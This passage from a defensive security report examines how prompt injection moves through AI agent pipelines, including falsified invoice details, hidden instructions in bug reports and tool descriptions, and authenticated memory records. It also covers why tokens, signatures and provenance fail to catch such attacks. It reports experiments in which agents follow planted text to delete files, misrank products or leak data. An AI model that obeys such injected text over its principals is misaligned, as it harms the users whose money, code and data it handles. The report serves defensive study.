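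The rates would probably be lower for current systems. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and the table gives the highest rate among the three for each route. The researchers also rewrote attack texts that failed in early rounds. But the texts were fixed once testing began, and an attacker who kept adapting might succeed more often. With 50 attempts, chance could move a rate of 48% by about 13 percentage points in either direction, so the ranking of individual routes is unreliable.

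*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a small test of newer models. Agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Haiku operated a crypto wallet in 20 trials, with each model attempting each of ten tasks once. Six of the tasks contained an injection, and one of these was an invoice with a false payment address. Both models ignored the invoice. Both proposed a deposit to a fake service that the attacker had planted in the documentation, but a check outside the model blocked it. The researchers had told the agents they were on a test network, which may have made them more cautious.

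### When a handoff weakens the attack

A summary can stop an attack by leaving it out. An order to delete files has no obvious place in a summary of an invoice, so an assistant that resisted the order would probably drop it or mention it as an oddity. But a good summary of an invoice should include the bank account number. An attacker who knows roughly what information the next reader needs can falsify that information.

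In their second attack, Safin and colleagues put a forged approval in a document, which the Researcher retrieved and summarised. The Validator received the summary with no indication of where the approval had come from. In some runs, they added another model call between the two to find and remove forged approvals. This call removed a forged approval in 97.2% of the trials, so the forgery must have come through the Researcher's summary in recognisable form nearly every time.

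Even so, the forged approval never led to an unsafe action. It was so blatant that it made the Validator more cautious, and the Validator also blocked about half of the legitimate tasks (59.3% in one set of runs and 49.1% in another). An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the company's work would have succeeded. With the extra model call, the Validator blocked 7.4% of the legitimate tasks, but it also approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, which the separate policy check then stopped. The experiment used one model, Gemma 4, and 60 tasks. Safin and colleagues expect a more plausible forgery could get past the Validator more often.

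A handoff can also remove evidence that would have revealed the attack. In the wallet tests in *Proof-Gated Signing*, a single agent carried out the whole task and could judge the invoice itself. In the invoice example, the payments agent receives a summary without the hidden text, so it has less reason to be suspicious than the assistant had. A stronger model in the payments agent would still lack what the summary left out.

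A narrower handoff would help more. If the assistant could pass on only the invoice number and the amount, and the agent took the bank account from the manufacturer's supplier register, the attacker's account number would never reach the payment order. The attacker would have to change the register or find another field that the agent relies on. But someone has to decide in advance which fields each task needs, and many companies use language models because their documents don't fit a fixed form.

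## Why do valid credentials not stop the attack, and what does least privilege change?

The payment system accepts the order for €18,400 because the payments agent holds a valid credential. A thief with a stolen credential has to use it before somebody cancels it or notices a login from an unfamiliar machine. The attacker in the invoice example faces neither risk, because the agent itself makes the request.

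### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The classic account of this problem, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), long predates language models. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler also kept statistics on how customers used the programming language. So that the compiler could update these statistics, Tymshare let it write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging information. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

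The compiler had two sets of permissions, the customer's and its own, and could not specify which set a particular write relied on. The code that wrote the debugging file had been correct until Tymshare extended the compiler's permissions, and Hardy did not blame it. Checking file names would not have solved the problem, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare let programs choose between their two sets of permissions, but some programs turned out to need more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

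Hardy's preferred remedy is a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Under this design, the customer hands over a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer who isn't allowed to write to the billing file can't hand over a capability to write to it.

The account number in the invoice example corresponds to the file name. The attacker can supply a number but can't spend the manufacturer's money, so the attack relies on the agent's permission to spend it. With capabilities, the purchasing department would give the agent a reference to the parts supplier, tied to the account in the supplier register. An attacker could write any number into a PDF but couldn't produce that reference.

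Capabilities work less well when a language model chooses among them. The compiler's programmers could fix in the code which file received the statistics and which received the debugging information. A payments agent might hold references to forty suppliers and choose one based on text it has read, so planted text could still make it pay the wrong supplier or pay the right one twice.

### Identity, permission and intent

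Ordinary access control checks who is calling a service (authentication) and whether that caller may do what it requests (authorisation). A service could also check whether the principal, the person or organisation the caller acts for, wanted this particular action, but ordinary access control does not include that check.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on research supercomputers, where many users share machines and storage. The agent runs with a scientist's login and file permissions while it follows instructions hidden in a data file. According to the paper, the defender's toolkit "checks identity, but not intent". Authentication succeeds because the login is genuine, and authorisation succeeds because the scientist is allowed to read the files. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may find little, since the agent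 still submits jobs and opens files much as before.

Services have mostly managed without checking intent because a person who logs in and submits a payment usually means to make it. Fraudsters exploit the exceptions, for example by emailing false bank details to an employee. It is less safe to assume intent when an agent submits the request on the person's behalf. The clerk meant to pay the supplier, but the payment system received only the agent's request to pay someone else.

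### How authority passes from a user to an agent

Suppose the clerk signs in and grants the payments agent a scope, which is a list of what it may do. This scope lets the agent read the payment history and pay suppliers up to €20,000. The manufacturer's authorisation server issues a token for that scope, and the agent attaches the token to each request. The simplest kind, a bearer token, works for whoever holds it.

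The agent then has a sub-agent check that nobody has already paid the invoice. If it passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also pay suppliers, though it only needs the history. A safer design gives the sub-agent a narrower token. In a format called macaroons, a holder can add restrictions to a token but can't remove them. The token ends in a code that the server computed from the contents and a secret key. To add a restriction, the holder uses the existing code as the key for computing a new one, then passes on the new code without the old. The recipient can't work backwards to the old code, so it can't restore the wider token. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, use tokens modelled on this format and state the rule as

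Scope(child) ⊆ Scope(parent),

which means that a token permits at most what its parent did.

Some tokens also record who an agent acts for. OAuth Token Exchange lets an agent swap its token for one that names both the user and the agent acting for them, with a chain of agents shown as a nested list. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) calls it the closest existing standard to a full record of delegation. In the invoice example, such a token could show that the sub-agent acts for the payments agent and the payments agent for the clerk, along with the scope and the expiry time. But the clerk really did grant that scope, and the token doesn't record where the account number came from, so it would look the same for an honest invoice.

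### What common agent software leaves out

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and still require the surrounding system to keep the agent within its delegated authority. They derive eight requirements. Each grant should trace back to a person, and should only get narrower as agents pass it on. Tokens should be short-lived and useless to anyone but the agent that received them, and keys should change regularly. Administrators should be able to revoke access quickly and trace every action. Software outside the model should make the access decisions.

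Dantuluri and Sundi compared these eight requirements with the defaults of four widely used agent tools. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which developers use to build agents, met none of them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, fully met one, short-lived tokens, and partly met five. They ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and the specification of MCP. The three toolkits don't claim to control access, so the result mainly shows that developers have to add the controls themselves. Many seem not to. A survey by Zhou and colleagues, which the paper cites, found that over 40% of 7,973 live remote MCP servers offered tools without any authentication.

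Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program between agents and tools that issues narrower tokens and checks every call. It rejected all 200,000 forged tokens and resisted 11 attacks on its design. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one bearer token. This difference follows from the set-up, because the broker allows exactly the actions in the sub-task, while the bearer token allows everything. The tests used no live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

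They also report that the broker blocks the confused deputy. That holds when planted text makes an agent do something outside its task, but their definition of the threat also includes an agent that performs a permitted action for the attacker's purpose. Paying suppliers is the payments agent's task, so the broker would approve the attacker's payment unless the delegated task specified the account. An audit by Mellafe Zuvic, which Dantuluri and Sundi cite, suggests that few systems check such details. None of the three agent toolkits it covered, including one for the payments company Stripe, rechecked permission by default against the actual values in each call, such as an account number.

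### Signed records of delegation

Dalugoda's proposal, HDP (Human Delegation Provenance), would store a person's authorisation and every later delegation in one signed token. The token identifies the person and the session, records in ordinary language what the person authorised, and can list permitted tools and cap the number of delegations. A digital signature covers all of this. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry with its identifier, the time and a summary of the action, and a new signature covers that entry and everything before it. A recipient can check the whole token offline with the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the current time.

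If someone alters an entry, its signature and all later ones fail. Cutting off the most recent entries would be harder to detect, because the signatures on the shorter chain still match.

Dalugoda claims that HDP makes some injected actions detectable afterwards. These include actions with a missing or invalid token, a forged authorisation, or a token copied from another session. But HDP doesn't enforce the scope it records, and Dalugoda says it doesn't prevent prompt injection. It also can't detect when planted text leads a legitimate agent to add a genuine entry with a misleading summary.

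The invoice attack would produce a flawless HDP record. The clerk authorised the payment of supplier invoices, the assistant's entry shows a summary, and the payments agent's entry shows a payment of €18,400. An investigator could at least use the record to find the summary quickly.

In the current version of HDP, the issuer's key signs every entry, so a signature proves that the issuer recorded the entry but not which agent produced it. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in the next version. As of March 2026, HDP was an individual submission to the IETF, the internet standards body, which had not adopted it. Of the 30 deployed agent systems in the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Dalugoda cites, only ChatGPT Agent used signed requests of any kind.

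### Hidden text in Azure DevOps

Software teams use Microsoft's Azure DevOps to store code and track bugs and other tasks. In July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reported that hidden prompt injections in the service could manipulate coding agents into using a developer's permissions to access sensitive data.

An agent can reach Azure DevOps through an MCP server, a program that turns the model's tool calls into requests to the service. *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, Defra, explains that this server runs in the user's authenticated session with the user's full permissions. Someone who can file a bug report but can't change the code can hide instructions in the report. If a developer asks an agent to look at the report, the model reads those instructions, and any tool calls that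 follow carry the developer's permissions. Defra gives the example of a hidden command to delete a repository, where a project's code is stored.

Azure DevOps would accept that command because the developer was authorized to give it. The customer who destroyed the billing records at Tymshare had to run the compiler, but here the attacker only has to write the report and wait for someone with wider access to open it with an agent.

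An administrator can narrow the agent's access with a setting in the server's configuration file. According to Defra, the setting restricts the agent to certain kinds of content, such as work items but not repositories or wikis. This would suit an agent that sorts bug reports, because hidden text could no longer make it read or delete code through the server. A coding agent needs both the report and the code, so the setting helps it less. The setting also doesn't limit which projects' code the agent can read. If a developer works on a public project and a confidential one, an agent fixing a bug in the public project would ideally have no access to the confidential one.

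### Fewer tools and separate identities

Least privilege means giving each component only the access its present task needs, and only for as long as needed. Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle in 1975 and added that a system should deny access by default. Hegelich and colleagues, who quote both rules, observe that coding agents routinely reverse this default because, once installed, they inherit the user's access to files, credentials and the network.

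Wide access can let an attacker turn a small breach into severe damage. Hegelich and colleagues cite an attack on the crypto exchange Binance in October 2026 and put the sum affected at about $6.34 billion. It began with malware on a developer's computer, not with a prompt injection. The attackers then used an internal AI tool to compromise two more engineers, took a token for deploying software, and reached the service that signs transactions. Storing a signing key in hardware can prevent attackers from copying it, but they don't need a copy if they can get the service to sign for them.

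A tool allowlist names the tools an agent may call. The payments agent only needs to read its queue and submit payment orders, so the manufacturer can remove its access to email, the web and the supplier register. Planted text then can't make it send out customer lists. But the invoice attack needs only the payment tool, which has to be on the allowlist.

An allowlist also assumes that a tool stays the same. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports an example from Microsoft in which a finance agent uses an outside service to look up extra information about invoices. The tool keeps its name and visible summary, but someone changes the description that the model reads to add an instruction to attach unpaid-invoice data to the agent's request. A list of approved names doesn't detect that change. Hegelich and colleagues record a hash of each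 tool's code at registration and refuse to run the tool if the code has changed. Customers can't inspect an outside service's code, so the check would have to cover the description instead.

An agent that uses a person's login can access everything that person can. Li and colleagues point out that a scientist on three projects gives an agent access to the data from all three, even when its task concerns only one. The ServiceNow attack exploited the same kind of unneeded access. Giving each agent its own identity, with access only to what its task requires, removes that unneeded access.

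The manufacturer could also separate paying suppliers from managing their details. The payments agent's identity would allow payments only to accounts already in the supplier register, and changing the register would require a different identity. The attacker's account isn't in the register, so the payment would fail unless the attacker first got the register changed. The email Barracuda described attempted something similar. Of the measures here, this one would do the most to stop the invoice attack. It has little to do with AI, since many firms already divide these duties between employees.

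### Narrow tokens and outbound limits

A token could expire after ten minutes and allow only one payment of €18,400. An attacker then couldn't drain the account through repeated orders or use a stolen token the following week. HDP tokens last 24 hours by default, although Dalugoda recommends a lifetime of minutes where security matters more.

If the token also names the account to pay, it is useless to the attacker when the software copies the account number from the supplier register, but it authorizes payment to the attacker when the number comes from the summary. Dantuluri and Sundi describe PAuth, which derives the permitted values from the user's request so that the receiving service can reject an injected one. PAuth would probably not work well here, because the clerk's request consists of the summary, which already contains the false number.

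Limits on outbound traffic, which restrict the addresses an agent can contact, matter most against data theft. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that the security company Capsule Security found that text entered in SharePoint forms could make agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio send data to servers the attacker controlled. The flaw is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, as Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). A list of approved addresses would block a direct transfer to such a server.

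But the payments agent has to reach the payment system, and in the invoice example the money leaves through that system. Data can also leave through permitted channels. Li and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent can hide data in its encrypted requests to its own model provider, which the limits have to allow. The attacker would still need some way to retrieve the data from the provider.

Li and colleagues' defence, AEGIS, monitors what the agent does on the machine as well as where it connects. Each task gets a list of permitted files, tools and addresses and a cap on outgoing data, and AEGIS can suspend or end a task that breaks these rules. The rules alone detected 75% of the attacks in the tests, and adding a search for known injection patterns raised this to 100%. A single payment order of ordinary size sent to the usual payment system would break none of the rules.

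### Withdrawing powers after untrusted text

A stricter approach lets an agent start with wide powers and removes them once it has read anything from outside. Hegelich and colleagues tested this on simulated coding work, using 12 five-step attacks and 12 five-step legitimate workflows. They compared their own system, ActiveSecHarness, with an ideal allowlist. The allowlist permitted the tools, programs, folders and web addresses that the legitimate work needed, but judged each step separately. ActiveSecHarness labels data for trustworthiness and secrecy and carries the labels across files and agents.

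| Defence | Attacks stopped | Legitimate workflows blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal allowlist | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Powers withdrawn after untrusted text | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| ActiveSecHarness | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The allowlist missed four attacks because it permitted every step in them. In one, text planted in a bug report led the agent to run a permitted program. Withdrawing powers from the agent once it had read a bug report, comment or similar text stopped all 12 attacks, with help from some file checks that the allowlist lacked. It also blocked ten legitimate workflows, because the agent could no longer edit code or run tests, and allowed only two purely local tasks.

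ActiveSecHarness did best, but the researchers wrote the tests as well as the system. There were only 12 cases of each kind, so the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 74% of attacks stopped and up to 26% of legitimate work blocked. The design also has a weakness that matters for the invoice attack. The system treats an agent's summary of a bug report as more trustworthy than the original. After writing the summary, the agent can edit code and run isolated tests, though it still can't use the network. A false fact that survives the summary could therefore end up in the code.

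Withdrawing permissions is close to all or nothing for the payments agent. If the summary is treated as untrusted, the agent can no longer make payments once it has read the payment details, but if the summary is trusted because an employee put it in the queue, the attack succeeds.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, recommends that an agent be able to do at most two of three things within one session: process untrustworthy input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

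A designer who applied the rule to each program separately would miss the invoice attack. The assistant reads untrusted PDFs and perhaps private files, but it can't act. The payments agent can reach a sensitive system and move money, but its input comes from an employee. Neither program has more than two of the properties, yet the assistant's summary carries text from the PDF into the payment. If the designer counts the summary as untrusted, the payments agent has all three, and someone has to supervise the payment.

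Two properties can be enough for harm. An agent that reads web pages and posts in a company's name could publish an attacker's message even if it has no access to private data.

### Shared storage and lost usefulness

Narrow permissions can also fail when jobs with different powers use the same storage. In one of the four attacks that the allowlist missed, an agent with access to a secret wrote it in encoded form to a notes file. A second agent, which could send data to a permitted web address, read the file and sent the contents there. The allowlist permitted each step. Shared storage can also carry instructions. Li and colleagues describe an attacker who leaves text in a temporary folder on a shared machine, where another user's agent may read it. A shared cache and over-broad tokens also contributed to the unauthorised Cline release.

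AEGIS raises an alert when one agent writes to a location and another reads from it soon afterwards. Agents that legitimately work together also do this, so administrators have to specify in advance which agents may share files.

Hardy had the same trouble at Tymshare, where each new restriction on opening files broke some legitimate program. The manufacturer would run into it with the first invoice from a new supplier. The payments agent can't pay a supplier that has no account in the register, so someone has to add an account number, which may well have come from a PDF.

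## What does a signature prove, and why do receivers read more into it?

The bank receives the order for €18,400 with the manufacturer's signature on it. The signature is genuine, but the bank still has to decide what it is evidence of.

### From digest to verified signature

*Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) describes how a publisher signs a software package. The publisher's software runs the whole package through a hash function, which produces a short value called a digest. Any change to the package changes the digest, and nobody has a practical way to construct a different package with the same digest. The software then uses the publisher's private key to compute a signature from the digest. The publisher releases the package, the signature and the matching public key.

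The user's software computes the digest of the package it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature fits. If *m* is the content the publisher signed, *m′* the content that arrived, and H the hash function, the two steps are

signature = Sign(private key, H(*m*))

Verify(public key, H(*m′*), signature) → accept or reject.

If the software accepts the signature, something with access to the private key signed exactly this content. The receiver needs separate evidence, usually a certificate, that the key belongs to the manufacturer. To conclude that the manufacturer wanted the payment, the receiver also has to assume that the key is used to sign only orders the manufacturer wanted. In the invoice example, the payment system signs every order it accepts, so that assumption is false.

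A provenance attestation is a signed statement of where and how an artefact was produced, and from what source. It gives the receiver more information about the artefact's history, but covers only what the build system could observe.

| Signed artefact | What a valid signature establishes | What receivers tend to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Software package | The publisher's key signed exactly these files. An attestation adds the source and the build service. | The files are harmless and the publisher meant to release them. |
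| Commit (a recorded change to a project's code) | The developer's key signed this change and the history it builds on. | The developer wrote the change and a colleague reviewed it. |
| Email | The sending domain's key signed the message or, with a personal certificate, the sender's key did. | The named person wrote the message and its contents are true. |
| Payment order | The company's key signed this amount and account number. | Someone at the company decided to pay this account. |

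These inferences are usually right, because most people sign things they have looked at and want. The inferences fail when an attacker can influence the content before it is signed. For instance, the altered invoice came from the supplier's real mailbox, so it would have carried the supplier's valid domain signature.

### An experiment with authenticated records

Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this failure on agents that read stored memory records. Software outside the model checked an authentication code on each record before the model could see it. Leong calls the code a signature but explains that it is an HMAC, which uses one shared key to create and check the code. Such a code shows that someone with the key produced the record. Unlike a public-key signature, it can't prove to an outsider which keyholder did, since the checker could have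 produced it too.

In Leong's test, a legitimate component took in text from an attacker and authenticated it as a record. The authentication check correctly passed because the component held the key and nobody had altered the record since. Leong then ran 100 trials on each of four models. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the action in the attacker's text every time, and GPT-5-nano did so in 62% of trials. A separate check at the tool blocked the attempts by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano. That check didn't cover the action requested of the other two models, and the action reached the tool in 38% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini and 100% with GPT-4.1-nano.

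The experiment doesn't show that authentication made the models more trusting. In another of Leong's tests, a stored note contained a casual request to delete files, with a reason but no claim of authority. Each of the ten models deleted files in at least 71 of 150 trials. The models may simply act on whatever is in their memory. The authentication check keeps out records from strangers, but a compliant model still has to judge the records that pass.

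In a later test with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the check rejected all 750 records that had a wrong key, altered content, an expired date, a reused identifier or no code. But when an authenticated record contained a request for a deletion in a folder where the agent had permission to delete files, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials. The software enforced its policy correctly, but the policy could not distinguish a deletion the user wanted from one the attacker had induced.

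These figures need some caution because Leong works alone, has not released the data, and nobody else has replicated the experiments. The first version appeared in August 2026, and a revision in October withdrew several claims and raised GPT-5.1's rate from 88% to 100%. The check rejects forged records by design, so the attempts on records that passed are more informative.

### The TanStack packages

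The compromise of TanStack in May 2026 shows the last step, from signed artefact to receiver, on a much larger scale. The attack began with a badly configured build process rather than prompt injection, so the case is evidence only about what happens once a malicious artefact has a valid attestation.

TanStack publishes open-source libraries for web applications through npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. One library is downloaded over 12.7 million times a week, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. On 11 May the attacker published 84 malicious package versions in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The public vulnerability record, Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, lists two malicious versions for each of the 42 packages.

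The project behind SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for securing how software is built, has published an analysis of the attack on TanStack. TanStack keeps its code on GitHub, where automated workflows test and release it. One workflow ran code from outsiders' proposed changes with TanStack's own access. The attacker proposed a change containing code that put altered files in a cache, a store of components that workflows reuse to save time.

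Unit 42 reports that the files stayed there for eight hours, until a maintainer made an ordinary update and the release workflow loaded them. The attacker's code then ran inside the genuine release process, took the temporary token that identifies this process to npm, and used it to publish the malicious packages directly. The workflow's tests failed, so its own publishing step never ran, but the packages were already public.

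The same token let the attacker obtain attestations through Sigstore, a public signing service. These attestations correctly recorded GitHub's build service, TanStack's repository and the release workflow on the main branch. SLSA describes them as indistinguishable from the attestations on legitimate packages. As with the invoice, the content had changed before it was signed.

The malware then stole credentials and republished itself in other projects' packages. By the end of the day, Unit 42 had counted 373 malicious versions across 169 npm packages. The software company Grafana Labs was among the receivers. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the incident was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

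### Build Levels 2 and 3

According to Unit 42, nobody had previously documented a worm whose malicious npm packages carried valid provenance at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA disputes the level. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification that defines the levels, sets out what each one requires:

| Level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provenance exists, though possibly unsigned | Helps prevent mistakes, but is easy to forge |
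| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | Prevents tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps signing secrets out of their reach | Prevents tampering during the build |

npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2. The TanStack attestations were valid, but the platform behind them lacked the isolation that Level 3 requires. A receiver can't discover this by verifying the signature, because the signature can be equally valid at either level. The receiver has to know how the platform works.

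The attack did three things that a Level 3 platform must prevent: one build planted files in another's cache, a build gained access to the signing identity, and one build influenced the environment of a later one. Someone who mistakenly believed that these packages had Level 3 provenance would wrongly conclude that the stronger protection had failed.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the published requirements support its account. SLSA also concedes that the standard does not cover the workflow setting that let the attacker in. Level 3 also does not establish that the source code is benign. If a coding agent merged a malicious change after reading forged data, as the agents in Choi and colleagues' tests did, a Level 3 platform would build that code faithfully and attach an accurate attestation.

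Moving to Level 3 can also mean trusting somebody new. On GitHub, developers currently reach it by using a shared release workflow instead of writing their own, so every project that uses the workflow has to trust whoever controls it.

### The Red Hat branch

Three weeks later, on 1 June, an attacker used a maintainer's compromised GitHub account to publish malicious packages under the name of the software company Red Hat. Unit 42 counted at least 32 packages. Again, there is no sign of prompt injection.

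BoostSecurity Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains how the packages obtained valid provenance. Changes to Red Hat's main branch required review, so the attacker created temporary branches, each with a counterfeit release workflow, and deleted them within about a minute. npm checked the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. The analysis was published before the investigation had finished, and it infers npm's settings for these packages from the success of the releases.

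TanStack's attestations looked entirely normal. But the Red Hat attestations named the temporary branches, so any receiver who compared the branch with the usual one could have spotted the attack.

### Signed purchases and signed tools

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signatures to record a user's consent when an agent shops for them. The Intent Mandate records what the user wants, the Cart Mandate lists the items, price and delivery, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment. The user approves and signs at each stage, and the merchant verifies all three. These signatures are better evidence of intent than the manufacturer's automatic signature, because a person has approved a specific cart.

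The agent still decides which products the user sees first. For *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent for AP2 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In one set of trials, they hid an instruction in a product description, as a dishonest merchant might. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in none of ten without the instruction. The mandates remained cryptographically valid throughout, including in the six trials where the ranking clearly contradicted the user's constraints, such as a preferred brand.

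In another ten trials, a dishonest user typed requests for other customers' data, and the agent disclosed some in two of them. This was a direct injection, and it had more to do with access to data than with what a signature means.

The experiment used one model, one shopping request and ten trials, so even if every trial succeeded, the true success rate could be about 70%. The researchers measured the ranking, not whether a person would have approved the purchase. A shopper who had asked for a particular brand might well notice the wrong one in the cart. But the merchant's payment processor can't tell from an approved cart whether the shopper saw a fair selection, and it has no reason to doubt that they did.

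An agent can also be the receiver, when its owner installs a signed tool. For *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues built a tool that extracts text from documents by sending them to an outside service. The tool extracted text correctly, but hidden code in it also kept data from earlier documents. In their running example, the tool processes a salary sheet and later an invoice, and it adds the salaries to the request it sends about the invoice, although the service is allowed to see invoices but not salaries.

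The tool had a valid signature, and the agent's software accepted only releases signed with the publisher's registered key. The tool still leaked data in all three trials, and again in all three trials under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files a tool may read and which addresses it may contact. MCPGuard blocked a direct transfer to an unapproved address, but the hidden data went to an approved one. Both controls worked as designed, but neither checked whether this data should go to that address.

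Aun and colleagues propose running each call in a temporary copy of the tool that receives only the data its destination may see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, though they wrote most of the attacks themselves. The design addresses data leaks but not harmful commands. The receiver no longer has to infer anything about the code from the signature, because the hidden code has nothing confidential to send.

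### People and verification marks

Automated systems make a significant share of package downloads, as Kalu and Davis point out, so often no person looks at the signature. If a company's software accepts any package with a valid attestation from the expected repository, whoever wrote that rule read too much into the attestation, and the software now applies the rule to every download.

The evidence on how people interpret signatures is weaker. BoostSecurity Labs compares provenance to the padlock in a web browser, which indicated only that the connection was encrypted, so phishing pages could display it too. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't measure how often people misread the padlock, let alone how developers or bank staff respond to a valid signature.

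The reporting on TanStack is one example of experts overestimating a mark. Unit 42 correctly explained that provenance identifies the process that built a package but doesn't show whether that process was compromised. Yet it credited the packages with a level of protection that the platform didn't provide, and SLSA notes that several other reports did the same. If specialists can make this mistake while analysing an attack, a developer choosing a library in a hurry probably can too. It would take experiments with people to establish how often that happens and whether clearer marks would help.

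### The case for signatures

Signatures are still useful despite these limits. Kalu and Davis argue that signing is needed even if registries such as npm are secure, because software often doesn't come directly from the registry. A company may download packages through its own cache or from a mirror (a copy of the registry on another server), or carry them on a disk into a network with no internet connection. The files then arrive with their signature but without the registry's login checks and records.

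A checksum, a digest published without a signature, is a weaker substitute for a signature. It can reveal that a file has changed, provided the attacker couldn't also replace the checksum, but it doesn't identify the publisher. Kalu and Davis rate signing as optional at most when two parties exchange software directly, and as important when a registry and a mirror stand between them. Their position paper argues for signing but doesn't measure how many attacks signing prevents.

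Signatures also force attackers to use harder methods. In a dependency confusion attack, someone registers an impostor package, hoping a company's software will install it by mistake. According to SLSA, Level 2 provenance is effective against this because the impostor can't produce an attestation from the genuine repository. The TanStack attacker had to get inside the real release process. Similarly, without signatures, anyone who could send the bank a message could try to pay themselves from the manufacturer's account.

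After an attack, a signature helps investigators find where things went wrong. npm has removed the malicious Red Hat packages, but Sigstore's public log still records the branches that produced them. In the invoice example, an investigator would know from the valid signature that nobody altered the order on its way to the bank, so the change must have happened inside the manufacturer or earlier.

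### Checks beyond validity

The table compares five checks a receiver can require beyond a valid signature. The expected-source results for both package attacks come from SLSA or BoostSecurity Labs. The results for TanStack's build outcome and rebuild come from SLSA. The other results are inferences from how each attack worked.

| Check | TanStack | Red Hat | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected source | Misses it, because every recorded detail is correct | Catches it if the check includes the branch | Misses it, because the order comes from the manufacturer |
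| Review record | Probably misses it, because the altered files came from the cache | Catches it, because nobody reviewed the temporary branch | Catches it if a new account needs a recorded approval |
| Build outcome | Catches it, because both release runs failed | Unknown | Misses it, because every step finished normally |
| Independent rebuild | Catches it if the build is reproducible | Depends on which version of the source the rebuilder uses | Catches it if a second system takes the account from the supplier register |
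| Signer's entitlement | Misses it, because the release workflow may publish | Catches it if only the main branch may publish | Catches it if the payment system may not choose new accounts |

To check that a package came from the expected source, the receiver lists in advance which repository, workflow, branch and build service should produce it, then compares the attestation with that list. The list should also state whether to expect an attestation, since the unauthorised release of Cline had none.

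A review record shows how a change entered the source code. Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification includes a Source Track for such records, with levels for a change's history and for continuous enforcement of a project's controls. The evidence can include who made the change, whether the project required a review, and whether its rules were in force at the time. This evidence can show that a review took place, but the reviewer may have missed a problem in the change.

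In the TanStack case, both runs that released malicious packages ended in failure, which is unusual for a real release. Standard tools for verifying SLSA provenance don't check the build outcome, though it would have been easy to check. The SLSA project estimates that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker might let the tests pass, so the absence of an alert is only weak evidence that a release is safe.

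In an independent rebuild, someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines, so a poisoned cache on the original platform can't affect the new copy. If the build is reproducible, meaning the same source always gives identical files, a difference between the copies reveals the tampering. The comparison can't detect malicious code in the source, because both copies will contain it.

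Few organisations can run all these checks on every package they use. SLSA's alternative is a verification summary, in which a trusted verifier examines the evidence and signs a single verdict. This saves work, but the receiver has another signature to interpret, which requires knowing which checks the verdict covers.

The most important check for the bank is whether the signer was entitled to give the instruction it signed. Leong distinguishes establishing who signed a record from establishing whether its content has authority. The manufacturer's payment system may be entitled to pay suppliers but not to decide where a supplier's money goes. Bankr's signature on the transfer from Grok's wallet was also valid, under a rule that entitled anyone to spend Grok's tokens if they could get Grok to post a request.

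The bank could pay only accounts on an approved list and require a different key to sign changes to that list. But if an employee updates the list from an assistant's summary of a PDF, the attacker's account number can still reach the bank with both signatures.

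## How did a GitHub issue title lead to an unauthorised release of Cline?

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run inside an editor such as VS Code or from the command line. Its makers develop it on GitHub, where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request). On 21 December 2025, they added a bot to sort new issues and write a first reply. On 17 February 2026, somebody outside Cline used one of its publishing tokens to release a new version of the command-line tool.

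### From an issue title to the publishing tokens

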